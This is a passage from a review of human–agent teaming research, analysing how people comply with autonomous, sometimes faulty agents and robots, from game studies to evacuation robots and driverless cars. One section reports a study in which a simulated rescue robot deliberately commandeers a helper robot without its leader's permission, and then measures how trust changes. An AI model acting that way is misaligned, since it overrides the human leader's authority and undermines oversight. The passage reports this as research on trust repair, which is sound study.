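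The "flexible" label is also uncertain. Hillesheim suggests that people whose redraws varied widely were adapting to the agent's reliability. But the range is only the difference between a person's highest and lowest number of redraws, so it doesn't show whether they redrew most when the agent was least reliable. Practice or tiredness could also produce a wide range. The three types did not differ significantly in their scores.

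Boubin and Rusnock's reliance rate would not work in this later experiment, because it depends on the two seconds in which a player can draw a route before the agent does, and the later agent left no such interval. The researchers could still calculate a compliance rate, which would be more informative if they did so separately for routes to the right and wrong planets.

### Why seconds are not a compliance rate

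Two people can have the same control time but different compliance rates, because control time measures how much work they do, while a compliance rate measures the share of opportunities on which they comply. Suppose both play the second round of the missile game, in which 45 missiles appear. One adjusts the crosshair for a quarter of a second on each of 20 missiles. The other spends five seconds on one awkward missile and leaves the agent alone on the rest. Both have a control time of five seconds. But if complying means accepting the agent's aim at a missile, the first player complied on 25 of 45 missiles, or 56 per cent, and the second on 44, or 98 per cent.

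The size of the agent's errors also affects control time directly. The crosshair moves at 800 pixels a second, so a player needs 0.05 seconds to correct a 40-pixel error and 0.25 seconds to correct a 200-pixel error. The player would therefore spend longer correcting a less accurate agent even if she were no more inclined to correct it.

A rate has the opposite weakness, because it treats every correction alike. It counts one rejected route whether a player bends the route slightly to avoid a collision or sends the ship to a different planet. Neither measure records when a player watches the agent closely and decides not to correct it. Daronnat and colleagues suggest that future studies could count corrections and record how long people monitor the agent without correcting it.

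### Removing the correction control

Like the synthetic pilot, both agents act without approval but fall short of level 10 because people can overrule them. The missile agent has even less authority than the routing agent, because its aim has no effect until the player fires. Both games test imperfect reliability well, because the researchers set reliability at several levels and players encountered errors repeatedly while they worked.

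It is less clear whether the agents are teammates. In each game, the player's work and the agent's affect each other, but their roles overlap, since the player can do everything the agent does. Hillesheim calls the routing agent an "equal" teammate because it can do its task without supervision. But the thesis also adopts conditions that require a teammate to be predictable and "directable", and nobody can direct a level-10 agent.

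The games are strongest at measuring compliance, because both record behaviour in detail. But most of that behaviour is people correcting the agent, so a study in which they couldn't do so would need other measures.

Hillesheim calls for studies of compliance when "a fully autonomous agent, which ignores the human user, has imperfect reliability", which is almost exactly the gap in research. The thesis's experiment doesn't fill that gap, because players could redraw every route, but a researcher could adapt either game to fill it with fairly small changes.

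In the missile game, the agent alone would control the crosshair, and the player would decide whether to fire each time it settled on a target. Her compliance rate would be the share of the agent's aims at which she fired. The researcher could calculate this rate separately for good and bad aims, and see whether players learn to tell them apart sooner when the agent's errors are predictable. Ammunition would have to be limited, since a player with unlimited shots might as well fire every time.

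In Space Navigator, the player would no longer be able to redraw the agent's routes. If the agent drew them immediately, she would have nothing to do, so the two-second delay would have to return. She could then prevent the agent from routing a ship by drawing its route first. Doing this more often after the agent had made errors would be a workaround. She could also steer her own ships around one that the agent had sent to the wrong planet, and the researcher could record how often she adjusted her routes to an error she could not correct.

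## Agents and robots that choose their own actions

The agents in the missile and spaceship games chose where to aim or what line to draw, and the player could correct them at any moment. Other researchers have let an agent decide which part of a shared job to do next, and the person sometimes could not correct it. Four of their experiments come close to the missing case. Two are block-moving games, one puts a robot in a squad of simulated soldiers, and in the fourth a rescue robot takes a helper from its human leader without permission.

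### A partner that never erred

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had 24 students at Delft University of Technology play the game Blocks World for Teams with a software partner. The game has nine rooms of coloured blocks, and the team must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a set colour order. The person and the agent each move a figure around the map. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in.

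Every student played once in each of four conditions, which gave the agent more and more of the decisions.

| Condition | What the student ordered | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Go to a room, enter it, pick up a block | Nothing |
| Combined steps | Go to and enter a room, deliver a colour | Only how to carry out the steps |
| Tasks | Find a colour or deliver it | Which room to search next |
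| Whole mission | Achieve the goal | Everything |

In the whole-mission condition, the agent needed only one command for the entire game. Johnson and colleagues say it "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human", which is the wording that defines level 10. They mention no command for stopping or redirecting it. The student had to start the agent, but most machines have to be started by someone, so this agent is closer to level 10 than the synthetic pilot or the aiming and routing agents.

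The agent reported when it had finished a task and sent no other information. It also made no mistakes, because the researchers gave it a perfect memory of the rooms it had visited and an efficient way of doing each task. They wanted to rule out failures caused by people trusting a faulty agent too much. They predicted that students would put less effort into directing a more autonomous agent but would know less about what it was doing, a lack of knowledge they call "opacity". They also predicted that at some point opacity would harm the team more than the saved effort helped it.

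Students found the agent less demanding as its autonomy rose, and they gave it fewer commands. They also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. In the whole-mission condition, the student and the agent wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour when the team needed different colours. This rarely happened in the other conditions, where the student chose the agent's colour. The agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often in the whole-mission condition than in any other.

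Johnson and colleagues attribute these problems to the neglect of interdependence, the fact that each player's best move depends on what the other is doing. If the agent is already carrying a red block, the student should look for the next colour, but she has no way of knowing what the agent is carrying. So an agent can be right about every block and still slow the team down. A software pilot would slow its team in the same way if it chose every site correctly but never told the photographer which one came next.

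It is less certain that the whole-mission agent made teams slower overall. Average completion times first improved and then worsened as autonomy increased, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while duplicating a piece of work added about 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues also point out that 83 per cent of the students (20 of 24) did not get their fastest time in the whole-mission condition. With four conditions, the expected figure would be 75 per cent (18 of 24) if autonomy made no difference.

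The students' opinions were clearer. Fifteen thought the team had performed best in the task condition, and four chose the whole-mission condition. They also preferred the task agent as a future partner, and one gave the reason "automatic, but still have control". However, a student who orders the agent to find a red block also knows that it is looking for a red block. The experiment took away control and knowledge together, so it can't show which one the students missed. Testing an agent that took no orders but announced each block before fetching it would separate the two effects.

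The researchers did not measure compliance. The duplicated blocks show that the students failed to fit their work to the agent's, but they couldn't see the agent's work, so this doesn't mean they refused to. The team was also loose, because the whole-mission agent could finish the game without help, whereas the photographer and the software pilot need each other to get a picture.

### Agents that failed half the time

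Chung and colleagues used a similar block-moving task but varied the agents' reliability. Thirty teams, each with two people and two agents, played ten trials. In some teams' trials both agents were 100 per cent reliable, in others both were 50 per cent reliable, and in a mixed condition there was one of each. The people searched for blocks of the target colour and ordered the agents to move them to the drop zone. The agents followed fixed rules to carry out these orders. After each trial, the people rated their trust in each teammate and in the team.

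Teams finished sooner when their members trusted the team more and gave more similar trust ratings. Faster teams also communicated more effectively, and their two human members communicated in more similar ways. But differences in the agents' reliability could explain these links, as they could explain the link between trust and control time in the missile game. Testing whether trust itself makes a team faster would require comparing teams with equally reliable agents.

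None of these measures amounts to compliance by people, because the people gave the orders and the agents followed them. The most useful behavioural measure is the number of commands per delivered block, since it depends partly on which agent people choose to use. Suppose that an unreliable agent simply fails to carry out half its commands, and someone has to repeat them. A team with two perfect agents would then need one command per block, and a team with two unreliable agents would need two. For a mixed team, write q for the share of commands that go to the perfect agent:

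commands per block = 1 / (q + 0.5(1 − q)) = 2 / (1 + q)

People need 1.33 commands per block if they split their commands equally, and 1.11 if they send 80 per cent to the perfect agent. This number would therefore show how strongly a mixed team favoured its better agent. But it reflects how people delegate, so it can't be used for agents that don't take orders.

People don't always judge two agents separately. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang of how people rate one agent in the presence of another. Some participants' trust in one agent moved closer to their trust in the other, some exaggerated the difference, and some showed no bias. The first pattern was more common than the second. These tendencies affected how people communicated and how well the team performed in the mixed condition. If they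 also affect compliance, a person might ignore a good agent's requests because another agent had performed badly.

The same laboratory has since given people more authority over agents. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) describes another block-moving study, in which one person leads a team of one human and two agents whose ability and integrity vary.

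A researcher could combine the two kinds of block-moving study by making the whole-mission agent unreliable and having it announce the colour it was about to fetch. The student could then leave that colour to the agent and look for the next one, or fetch the same colour herself as insurance. Suppose that a duplicate costs 30 seconds, and that a failure nobody has insured against costs 90. If the agent succeeds with probability p, fetching a duplicate is worthwhile when

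(1 − p) × 90 > 30,

which is when p is below about 67 per cent. She should therefore work around an agent that is 50 per cent reliable and leave one that is 80 per cent reliable alone. The share of announced blocks that she duplicated would show whether she did so, even though she could not give the agent a single order.

### A robot that explained its mistakes

US Army researchers studied a robot that made errors and that people could not direct. Their Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that travels with a squad of soldiers, chooses its own actions and displays information about them. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied the robot's reliability and how much of its reasoning it displayed. Participants watched the squad and judged the robot.

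The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, a press release about the study, reports that people lost confidence in the robot after it made a mistake, even when it was open about its reasoning. They kept rating it as less reliable after it stopped making errors. These ratings slowly improved, but for the rest of the experiment, people who had seen an error remained less sure of their own assessments than people who had not. The experiment therefore can't show how long that doubt would have lasted.

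An observer who has seen a robot make one error can reasonably keep some doubt about it. She knows that the robot can fail but not how often, and she can learn little about that from a few good decisions afterwards. An explanation doesn't remove this doubt either, because a robot can explain a bad decision as fully as a good one.

Participants watched the robot but could not intervene. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier work as one-way communication, in which the agent reported its perceptions, goals and actions "without input from the human". From the participants' point of view, the robot had level-10 authority and made mistakes, a combination that the block-moving studies lack. But a soldier in the squad would have to decide whether to follow the robot, wait or go another way. Participants only had to form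 an opinion, so a low rating doesn't show what a participant would have done in the soldier's place.

According to the 2022 report, people in these one-way experiments trusted a robot more and thought it was more intelligent when it disclosed more about its goals, expected results and uncertainty. This is compatible with the press release, because explanations can raise trust in general even if they don't stop a visible mistake from reducing it.

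In the later experiment, the 32 participants could reply to the robot. They watched the area around a building and identified the people passing through while the robot searched inside. When the robot identified someone, it asked whether its assessment was accurate, and a participant who said no could choose an explanation from a list. Participants' performance depended more on how busy they were than on whether the robot communicated in a directive style.

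Wright and colleagues chose two-way communication partly because they expected that any squad leader would need, and be able, to give a robot new goals. Rebensky and colleagues stopped at level 7 because they expected something similar of drones. Both groups steered away from agents that ignore people because of how they expected the military to operate.

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) reports an experiment on what people in teams formed at short notice do when their messages get no response. Each participant worked with two robots, Blue and Red. In one group communications worked throughout, and in the other the robots became unresponsive.

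| Average per participant | Full communications | Interrupted communications |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the Blue robot | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the Red robot | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Time to finish | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

People with unresponsive robots sent nearly three times as many messages. They also took longer, but they still sent about twice as many messages per minute (roughly 4.2 against 2.0). The groups did not differ significantly in how many tasks they completed with the robots. People seem to have reacted to silence by trying harder to get through, and there is no sign that they gave up on the robots.

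They may have expected the connection to come back. A person who knows that an agent never takes orders has no such reason to keep sending it messages, so the number she sends could be a useful measure at level 10. If she is still sending instructions after an hour, she has probably not accepted that the agent will ignore them.

### A rescue robot that took the helper

People in the Army's experiment had no part in the robot's work. For the Delft master's thesis *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) gave a person and two robots a shared job and had one of the robots exceed its authority.

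The person led a team that had up to 30 minutes to search 14 buildings in a simulated town and carry injured people to safety. A robot called RescueBot explored by itself, while another called HelperBot followed orders. RescueBot had to ask the person before using HelperBot. Carrying a critically injured victim took two team members, and only the robots could clear a fallen tree.

About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot, without asking, to help it clear an obstacle or carry a victim, and the person could not prevent it. Kroon chose an action that served the mission because participants might otherwise have objected on moral grounds. RescueBot therefore ignored the leader's authority but made no mistake about the rescue itself.

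RescueBot then tried to repair the damage by promising all 30 participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also gave back authority. It recommended removing the stones and left the decision to the person, instead of announcing "I will remove the stones". These participants also got a button that banned RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, and pressing it again lifted the ban.

Participants rated RescueBot on a 14-question trust scale from 0 to 100 at three points.

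| Average trust | Before the breach | Just after it | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and returned authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups after the repair, by 1.4 points among people who got only the promise and by 5.9 points among those who also got authority back. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With 15 people in each group and so much variation between them, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. A gap almost as large as the one after the repair had already appeared by chance. By the second rating, trust had fallen by 6.2 points in one group and 2.1 in the other, although RescueBot had behaved identically towards both up to that point.

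The experiment also cannot show that the breach caused the loss of trust, because every participant experienced the breach. Trust might well have fallen even if RescueBot had always asked permission, because the simulation became much slower. Each step took about a tenth of a second at the start and more than a second towards the end, and several participants complained that the robots were slow.

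Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of the breach, which is plausible but untested. The data don't support Kroon's second explanation, that returning authority gave people more to do and this extra load hurt their trust. Load was not significantly higher in the group with the button, and within that group, people who reported more load tended to lose less trust (a correlation of 0.56).

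### What people did with the returned authority

The record of button presses is the thesis's best evidence about behaviour. Of the 15 people with the button, six never used it. The other nine banned RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, and eight of them later lifted the ban. Five of the eight then imposed it again, and two of those five lifted it a second time. By the end of the mission, RescueBot was free to call on HelperBot in 11 of the 15 teams.

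So most people left RescueBot with the power it had abused, or gave that power back, while average trust in it was falling. They may have done so out of necessity because, as Kroon notes, a person who kept the robots apart might have to go and help RescueBot herself. Some may also have pressed the button just to see what it did. The presses can't show whether behaviour recovered, because nobody had the button before the breach and people who got only the promise never had it, so the presses can't be compared with earlier ones or between groups.

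A better measure was available. RescueBot often asked the person to choose between doing a job alone and doing it together with HelperBot, and the software recorded the answers. This is compliance with a request that the person is free to refuse. Kroon defines a measure called "willingness to send HelperBot" for the periods before and after the breach, but the thesis reports no results for it. The definition also has a flaw, because it divides the share of requests granted by the length of the period:

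willingness = (requests granted / requests made) / minutes in the period

The score divides the share of requests granted by the length of the period in minutes. A person who grants 8 of 10 requests in the first 4 minutes scores 0.2, and if she grants 8 of 10 in the next 20 minutes, she scores 0.04. Her willingness appears to have dropped by 80 per cent, but it hasn't changed. The share alone would be a proper compliance rate.

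Some participants may not have noticed the breach. One wrote that the robots "performed 100% on my decisions". Another felt that "control could be taken from me at any time", partly because the robot could stop asking questions. But when Kroon checked the logs of people who had complained that the robots went silent, some of the robots appeared to have been waiting for a reply to a message that the person had missed or answered wrongly. A robot that can't act without permission may therefore seem to be ignoring its leader.

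The sample was also narrow. Kroon recruited participants from his social network. Of the 30, 26 were between 25 and 34, and 20 had a master's degree. None took part as a professional rescuer with experience of a real chain of command, so the usual doubt about student samples applies, even though the participants were not necessarily students. People who know the researcher may also be more patient with his robots than strangers would be.

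### What each experiment gave up

The table sets the four experiments against the features of the missing case.

| Experiment | No approval or override | Imperfect reliability | Teammate | Compliance measured as behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Nearly; the person starts the agent | No | Partly; the agent can finish alone | No |
| Chung and colleagues | No; people give the orders | Yes | Yes | No |
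| Autonomous Squad Member | Yes, for the participants | Yes | No; they only watched | No |
| Kroon | For one action | Partly; a breach of authority, not a wrong decision | Yes | Partly; button presses |

Johnson and colleagues used agents that made no errors, so they could study opacity without the complication of misplaced trust. Chung and colleagues allowed errors but not independence, which made reliability easy to define, because anyone can check whether an agent moved the block it was told to move. An agent that makes its own plan is harder to mark right or wrong. The whole-mission agent chose every block sensibly by its own rules, but a student who found it carrying the same colour as her could fairly have called that a mistake.

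The Army researchers used an independent robot that made errors, but their participants shared no work with it. An advantage of this design is that everyone can see the same mistakes, since onlookers can't change what the robot does. When people take part, their choices affect which errors they encounter. Kroon accepted that complication and built a team whose members needed each other, but limited the unapproved action to a single moment and otherwise left the person in charge.

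These compromises are understandable, but the features can be combined. In the synthetic pilot experiment with scheduled failures, people worked closely with an agent and every crew still encountered the same kinds of errors. Compliance received the least attention in all four experiments. In Kroon's experiment it would have been the easiest feature to add, because the software already recorded how people answered each of RescueBot's requests.

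## Robots and agents that make requests of people

Other researchers have run experiments focused on requests like those of Kroon's rescue robot. In this work, compliance means doing what the robot or agent asks, and a person can refuse even at level 10.

### A robot guide in a smoky hallway

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment, in which 26 people each followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot led 13 people straight there, but with the other 13 it first went round in circles in a nearby room. A hidden experimenter steered the robot, making this a Wizard-of-Oz study.

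While each participant sat in the meeting room, reading an article and filling in a survey, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the participant came out, the robot directed her away from the route she had come in by, contradicting an emergency exit sign. All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go round in circles a few minutes earlier.

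The researchers had expected many of those 13 to refuse, because people in their simulations had done so. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people found their way through a virtual maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. In an emergency version, the participant's character would die unless it got out within 30 seconds. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that people's willingness to follow the robot fell by 50 per cent after it had guided them badly once. A simulated office scenario much like the real one also produced a large drop.

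In the real building, the robot's earlier poor performance made no measurable difference to whether people followed it, but groups of 13 are too small to rule out a difference. Even if only 80 per cent of people were willing to follow a robot that had just gone the wrong way, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The researchers then tested worse robot failures on 16 more people, in groups of five or six. They told some participants that the robot was broken. In one condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for instructions and 3 left through the marked exit. The first 26 had all followed, so the three refusals must have come from the last 16. Wagner and colleagues count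 only two refusals. At least 13 of those 16 people therefore followed or waited beside a robot that they had good reason to think was faulty.

People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked. That distinction is sensible, because an error during the evacuation is direct evidence about whether the robot can find an exit, while a detour on the way to a meeting might not be.

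### Whether people believed in the fire

Many participants probably didn't think they were in danger. Wagner reports in a set of slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that they gave the experiment low scores for realism. Some said they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel at immediate risk, and several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Ethics rules prevent researchers from exposing people to a real fire. Wagner and colleagues point out that people followed the robot whether or not they found the scene realistic, but anyone who thought the fire was fake had little to lose by following.

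Even participants who did not trust the robot had a reason to comply, because volunteers in a university study can assume that the experimenters have made the building safe and want them to go where the robot points.

When the researchers asked people whether they had trusted the robot, 81 per cent said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from what they had done. Many had concentrated almost entirely on the robot and had not noticed the exit sign, so they had not chosen the robot over the sign.

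*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rate of following in a later experiment. The researchers set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The paper says 95.28 per cent followed it, which fits 101 people out of 106, so the calculation may leave out a few participants. Wagner was also on this team, so the result isn't an independent replication. The overall rate also doesn't compare robots with good and bad records, so the evidence that a bad record makes no difference still comes from the small groups in the first experiment.

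Booth and colleagues tested compliance without a visible experimenter. According to Wagner and colleagues, Booth's robot stood outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by, who didn't know they were in an experiment, to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 per cent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 per cent of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people said they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

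No experimenter had vouched for this robot, although students may have guessed that it was a university project. The robot only asked for someone to open a door, so students did not need to believe that it was good at anything. Ordinary helpfulness could explain much of their behaviour, and could also make people in a team more likely to comply with an agent's requests.

The evacuation experiment comes closer than the earlier experiments to testing compliance with an unreliable, fully autonomous teammate. Wagner and colleagues contrast an operator, who can interrupt a robot, with an evacuee, who "has no control over the robot". The robot made errors, and the researchers recorded how people responded. But it was hardly a teammate, because participants could leave the building without it and had no part in its work except to follow. Each participant also made only one decision in the emergency,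 so the experiment can't show how compliance changes as errors accumulate.

### Strange requests from a faulty robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, studied requests made without the pressure to hurry and obey that a fire creates. A home companion robot, which worked correctly for some participants and behaved faultily for others, asked them to do several unusual things. The faults significantly changed what people thought of the robot, but according to Wagner and colleagues, participants still carried out an odd request despite any earlier errors.

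In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video from another room. The robot's physical presence seems to have made the strange request harder to refuse.

Strange requests are useful for measuring compliance because hardly anyone would do what they ask unprompted. A photographer who gets her camera ready when the software pilot asks her to may just want the picture, but if she throws away a book, the request is almost certainly the cause. The disadvantage is that a participant may guess that a strange request is a test of whether she will comply, and go along to oblige the researchers, particularly if the books belong to them.

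### A coach that asks for more practice

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) studied deference to robots more directly. It adapted the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, which tested whether people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter urged them to. Haring and colleagues replaced the shocks with tedious practice.

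Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, and a coach told them how many they had found. They could practise until they felt ready for a test, and the software showed them invented scores just above the pass mark. The first four times a participant pressed the button to start the test, the coach asked her to keep practising, and the fourth time it told her that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first press and the fifth.

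| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 US Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 min | 27.6 min |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 min | 8.8 min |
| Roomba, a modified robot vacuum cleaner | 9.8 min | 11.4 min |
| Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall | – | 7.8 min |

People practised more than twice as long for the human coach as for any robot. Practice times did not differ significantly between the robots, so neither a human-like body nor a large one made people more compliant. However, the robots all used the same script and synthetic voice, which may have mattered more to participants than their bodies.

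Half of the civilians had the coach in the room and practised for 15.6 minutes on average. The other half saw it on live video and averaged 11.7 minutes. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but became narrowly significant once the researchers accounted for how long people had practised before the first press. Having the coach in the room had no significant effect on the number of images people examined. Physical presence therefore mattered much less than in the experiment with the books.

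The cadets' human coach had an advantage over the robots. She was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were probably in their first year, so she outranked them outside the experiment as well. The civilians had no such relationship with their coach, but they also complied much more with a human than with a robot.

The ten minutes of extra practice were the total across four requests. Civilians with the Nao examined 28 extra images on average, or about seven per request, compared with 21 per request for those with the human coach. Seven of the 74 civilian volunteers did not finish within the allotted hour, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If those seven ran out of time because they kept agreeing to practise, the reported averages are too low.

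The experiment had no group without a coach, so it isn't clear how much of the extra practice the coach caused. Participants couldn't know that the fifth press of the button would work, so one who pressed it and was told to continue might have concluded that the test wasn't available yet. Two participants, both with the Roomba, never complied. Others may have carried on because they saw no way to stop.

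Even so, belief in the coach's competence probably doesn't explain much of the practice. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them learn, and in its last two requests the coach itself said their performance was already good enough. But Haring and colleagues did not vary the coach's reliability, so their study doesn't show whether a coach with a record of bad advice would have had less influence.

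### Rank and human-likeness

If people defer to agents as they do to superiors, they should comply more with an agent of higher rank. Gall and Stanton (2024) tested this in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, with 31 people who played an air-traffic control game, guiding aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip. An agent recommended routes, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10 per cent each. Every participant had two stars. The agents had one, two or three stars and either a human-like or a machine-like picture.

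Participants could accept a recommendation, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves, so the "teammate" was a recommendation aid, at about level 4. Gall and Stanton recorded 1,688 acceptances and 6,507 other responses, an acceptance rate of 21 per cent. This is far below the usual rates for advice, but the figures aren't directly comparable because they counted taking manual control as a refusal.

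Participants' odds of accepting a recommendation were about a third lower for machine-like agents than for human-like ones. The odds were 56 per cent higher for one-star agents than for three-star agents, whereas deference to rank would have produced the opposite effect.

Both results are uncertain. Participants rated each agent from 1 (follower) to 7 (leader), and the averages for all six agents fell between 3.75 and 3.95, so the stars seem to have had almost no effect on these ratings. The human-like agents also greeted participants aloud while the machine-like ones stayed silent, so the voice may have mattered more than the picture. Participants could not see any of the pictures during the missions.

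The way Gall and Stanton counted responses could also have produced the effect of rank. They recorded 3,231 responses to three-star agents and 2,235 to one-star agents, although everyone played the same number of missions with each. If participants had accepted the same number of recommendations from each of the three ranks, about 563, the acceptance rate would have been 17 per cent for three-star agents and 25 per cent for one-star agents. The odds ratio would then have been 1.6, close to the 1.56 that Gall and Stanton report.

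*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* studied automated teammates in armoured vehicles that gave orders instead of recommendations. Participants decided whether to fire on drones and armed robots, and received directives from a person, a Nao robot and a computer voice. The researchers warned them that the directives might be wrong and told them to use their own judgement. Less experienced participants ignored all the directives, including the person's, so they were not reacting against machines in particular. Because of the warning, participants had permission to disobey, unlike those in the coaching experiments.

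### Requests with a time limit

*Human-system collaboration and communication methods in a synthetic test environment* (Champoux, Klinefelter and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure whether members of a busy team comply with an agent's requests when they have other work waiting. Four teams of three people each played 36 rescue missions in the video game Minecraft over six weeks. One player treated victims, one carried them, and one cleared rubble. A program presented as an AI sent them guidance based on fixed rules, unprompted in some missions and only when players asked for it in others.

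A team complied if it took the action the program called for within a set time. Champoux and colleagues planned to compare compliance between the two kinds of mission, but their presentation gives no compliance results.

This measure would suit a level-10 agent, because it doesn't require a button for accepting or overruling anything. But it needs a baseline, since a medic who gets a message to treat a nearby victim would probably have done so anyway.

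The researchers' records could supply a baseline. They planned to count the situations in which guidance was available, including when players had to ask for it, so they could see how often teams took the right action when nobody had asked for it. This baseline would be imperfect because players may be less likely to ask when they already know what to do.

### Three reasons to follow a faulty agent

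After the evacuation experiment, Wagner suggested that the more important question might be how to prevent people from trusting robots too much (World Economic Forum, *Would you trust a robot to save your life?*, 2016). But people may follow a faulty robot for reasons other than trust, such as believing it is competent, deferring to it as an authority, or knowing of nothing better to do.

A small extension of the rule for following advice shows how the three reasons differ. Suppose that an evacuee gets G if the robot leads her to an exit and L if it leads her to a dead end. Write A for the value of the best alternative she knows of, and S for the discomfort of disobeying. If she thinks the robot is right with probability p, she follows it when

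pG + (1 − p)L > A − S,

which is the same as

p > (A − S − L) / (G − L).

If she believes the robot is competent, p is high. If she is deferential, S is large, and if she has no better option, A is small. Let G be 10 and L be 0. If she knows another exit worth 8 and doesn't mind disobeying, she follows the robot only if she thinks it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. If her reluctance to disobey takes 3 off that value, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If she doesn't mind disobeying but hasn't noticed another exit, so that A is only 1, the threshold is 10 per cent. An observer who sees her follow the robot can't tell which of these reasons applied.

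The clearest evidence that people follow a robot for lack of a better option comes from another version of the virtual maze, in which participants earned up to a dollar for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, their willingness to follow it fell by only 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the emergency version. Wagner and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that those who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance. Under their definition, trusting someone requires having an alternative, so evacuees who saw no other way out may not have trusted the robot.

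People in the simulations followed the robot less after it had failed, so belief in its competence clearly matters. That belief can also depend on what the robot tells them. In a simulated office, the robot apologised for its detour or promised to do better, either straight after the mistake or later, when the emergency began. According to Wagner's slides, trust was 23 per cent after the early messages and 70 per cent after the late ones. Kroon's rescue robot made its promise soon after taking the helper without permission, which may be one reason people's trust in it didn't recover.

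The evidence for deference is less direct. Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that the evacuation robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, and Wagner and colleagues cite research finding that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. The coaching experiments support deference better, because people kept practising for a coach that had told them they were already good enough, although some may have done so because they thought the button didn't work. The results also suggest that robots had much less authority than people.

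None of these experiments varied all three causes, but a new evacuation experiment could. Half the participants would first see the robot find exits correctly, and the other half would see it fail. A building manager would then tell half of each group that the robot was in charge, and tell the rest that it had no official role. Half the participants in each of the resulting four groups would also learn beforehand where the nearest exit was. If people follow the robot because they think it is competent, its record should have the largest effect. The manager's announcement should matter most if they are deferring to authority, and knowing the exit should matter most if they lack a better option.

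Researchers would need about 60 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 90 to 70 per cent. About 120 people would be enough for all three comparisons, because every participant would count in each one.

The manager's announcement might also make people think the robot is more competent. The researchers could check this by asking participants, before the alarm, how likely the robot is to find an exit. Asking then would also prevent participants from inferring their trust from what they had done, as they may have in the original experiment.

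The same design would work for the drone crew. The experimenter would vary the software pilot's track record, whether a commander had told the photographer to follow its requests, and whether she had other useful work to do. Unlike an evacuee, she would face many requests in one session, so the experimenter could also test whether each reason for complying weakens as the pilot makes more errors.

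## Pedestrians and driverless cars

A pedestrian at the kerb can't control a driverless car, and there may be nobody in the driver's seat to signal to. She must decide whether to cross based on the car's behaviour and display. The people who followed the evacuation robot were in a similar position, but few of them seem to have felt in danger. If a car's display indicates that it will stop but it doesn't, the car can hit a pedestrian within seconds.

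Driverless cars are also useful for studying compliance because stepping into the road is easy to record. A researcher can measure when a pedestrian stepped out, how far she went and how fast the car was moving.

### What the car displays

Drivers and pedestrians sometimes use eye contact or hand gestures to settle who goes first. Engineers have proposed replacing these signals in driverless cars with external displays that use lights, symbols, text or sound. One Mercedes concept car projects a zebra crossing onto the road, and another design shows a smile on the front grille.

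Pedestrians comply with such a display by crossing when it indicates that the car will yield and waiting when it indicates that the car won't. It isn't always clear whether the display is a request. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) cites research in which some people took a display as an instruction to cross and others as a statement of the car's intentions.

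An accurate display can also mislead people. In the experiment reported in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), participants watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would start to cross. Some saw a display that meant "I am braking", and others saw one that meant "I intend to yield to you". People repeatedly took the braking message to mean that the car would yield to them, although a car can brake for many other reasons. A measure of reliability that counts only false messages would not detect this problem.

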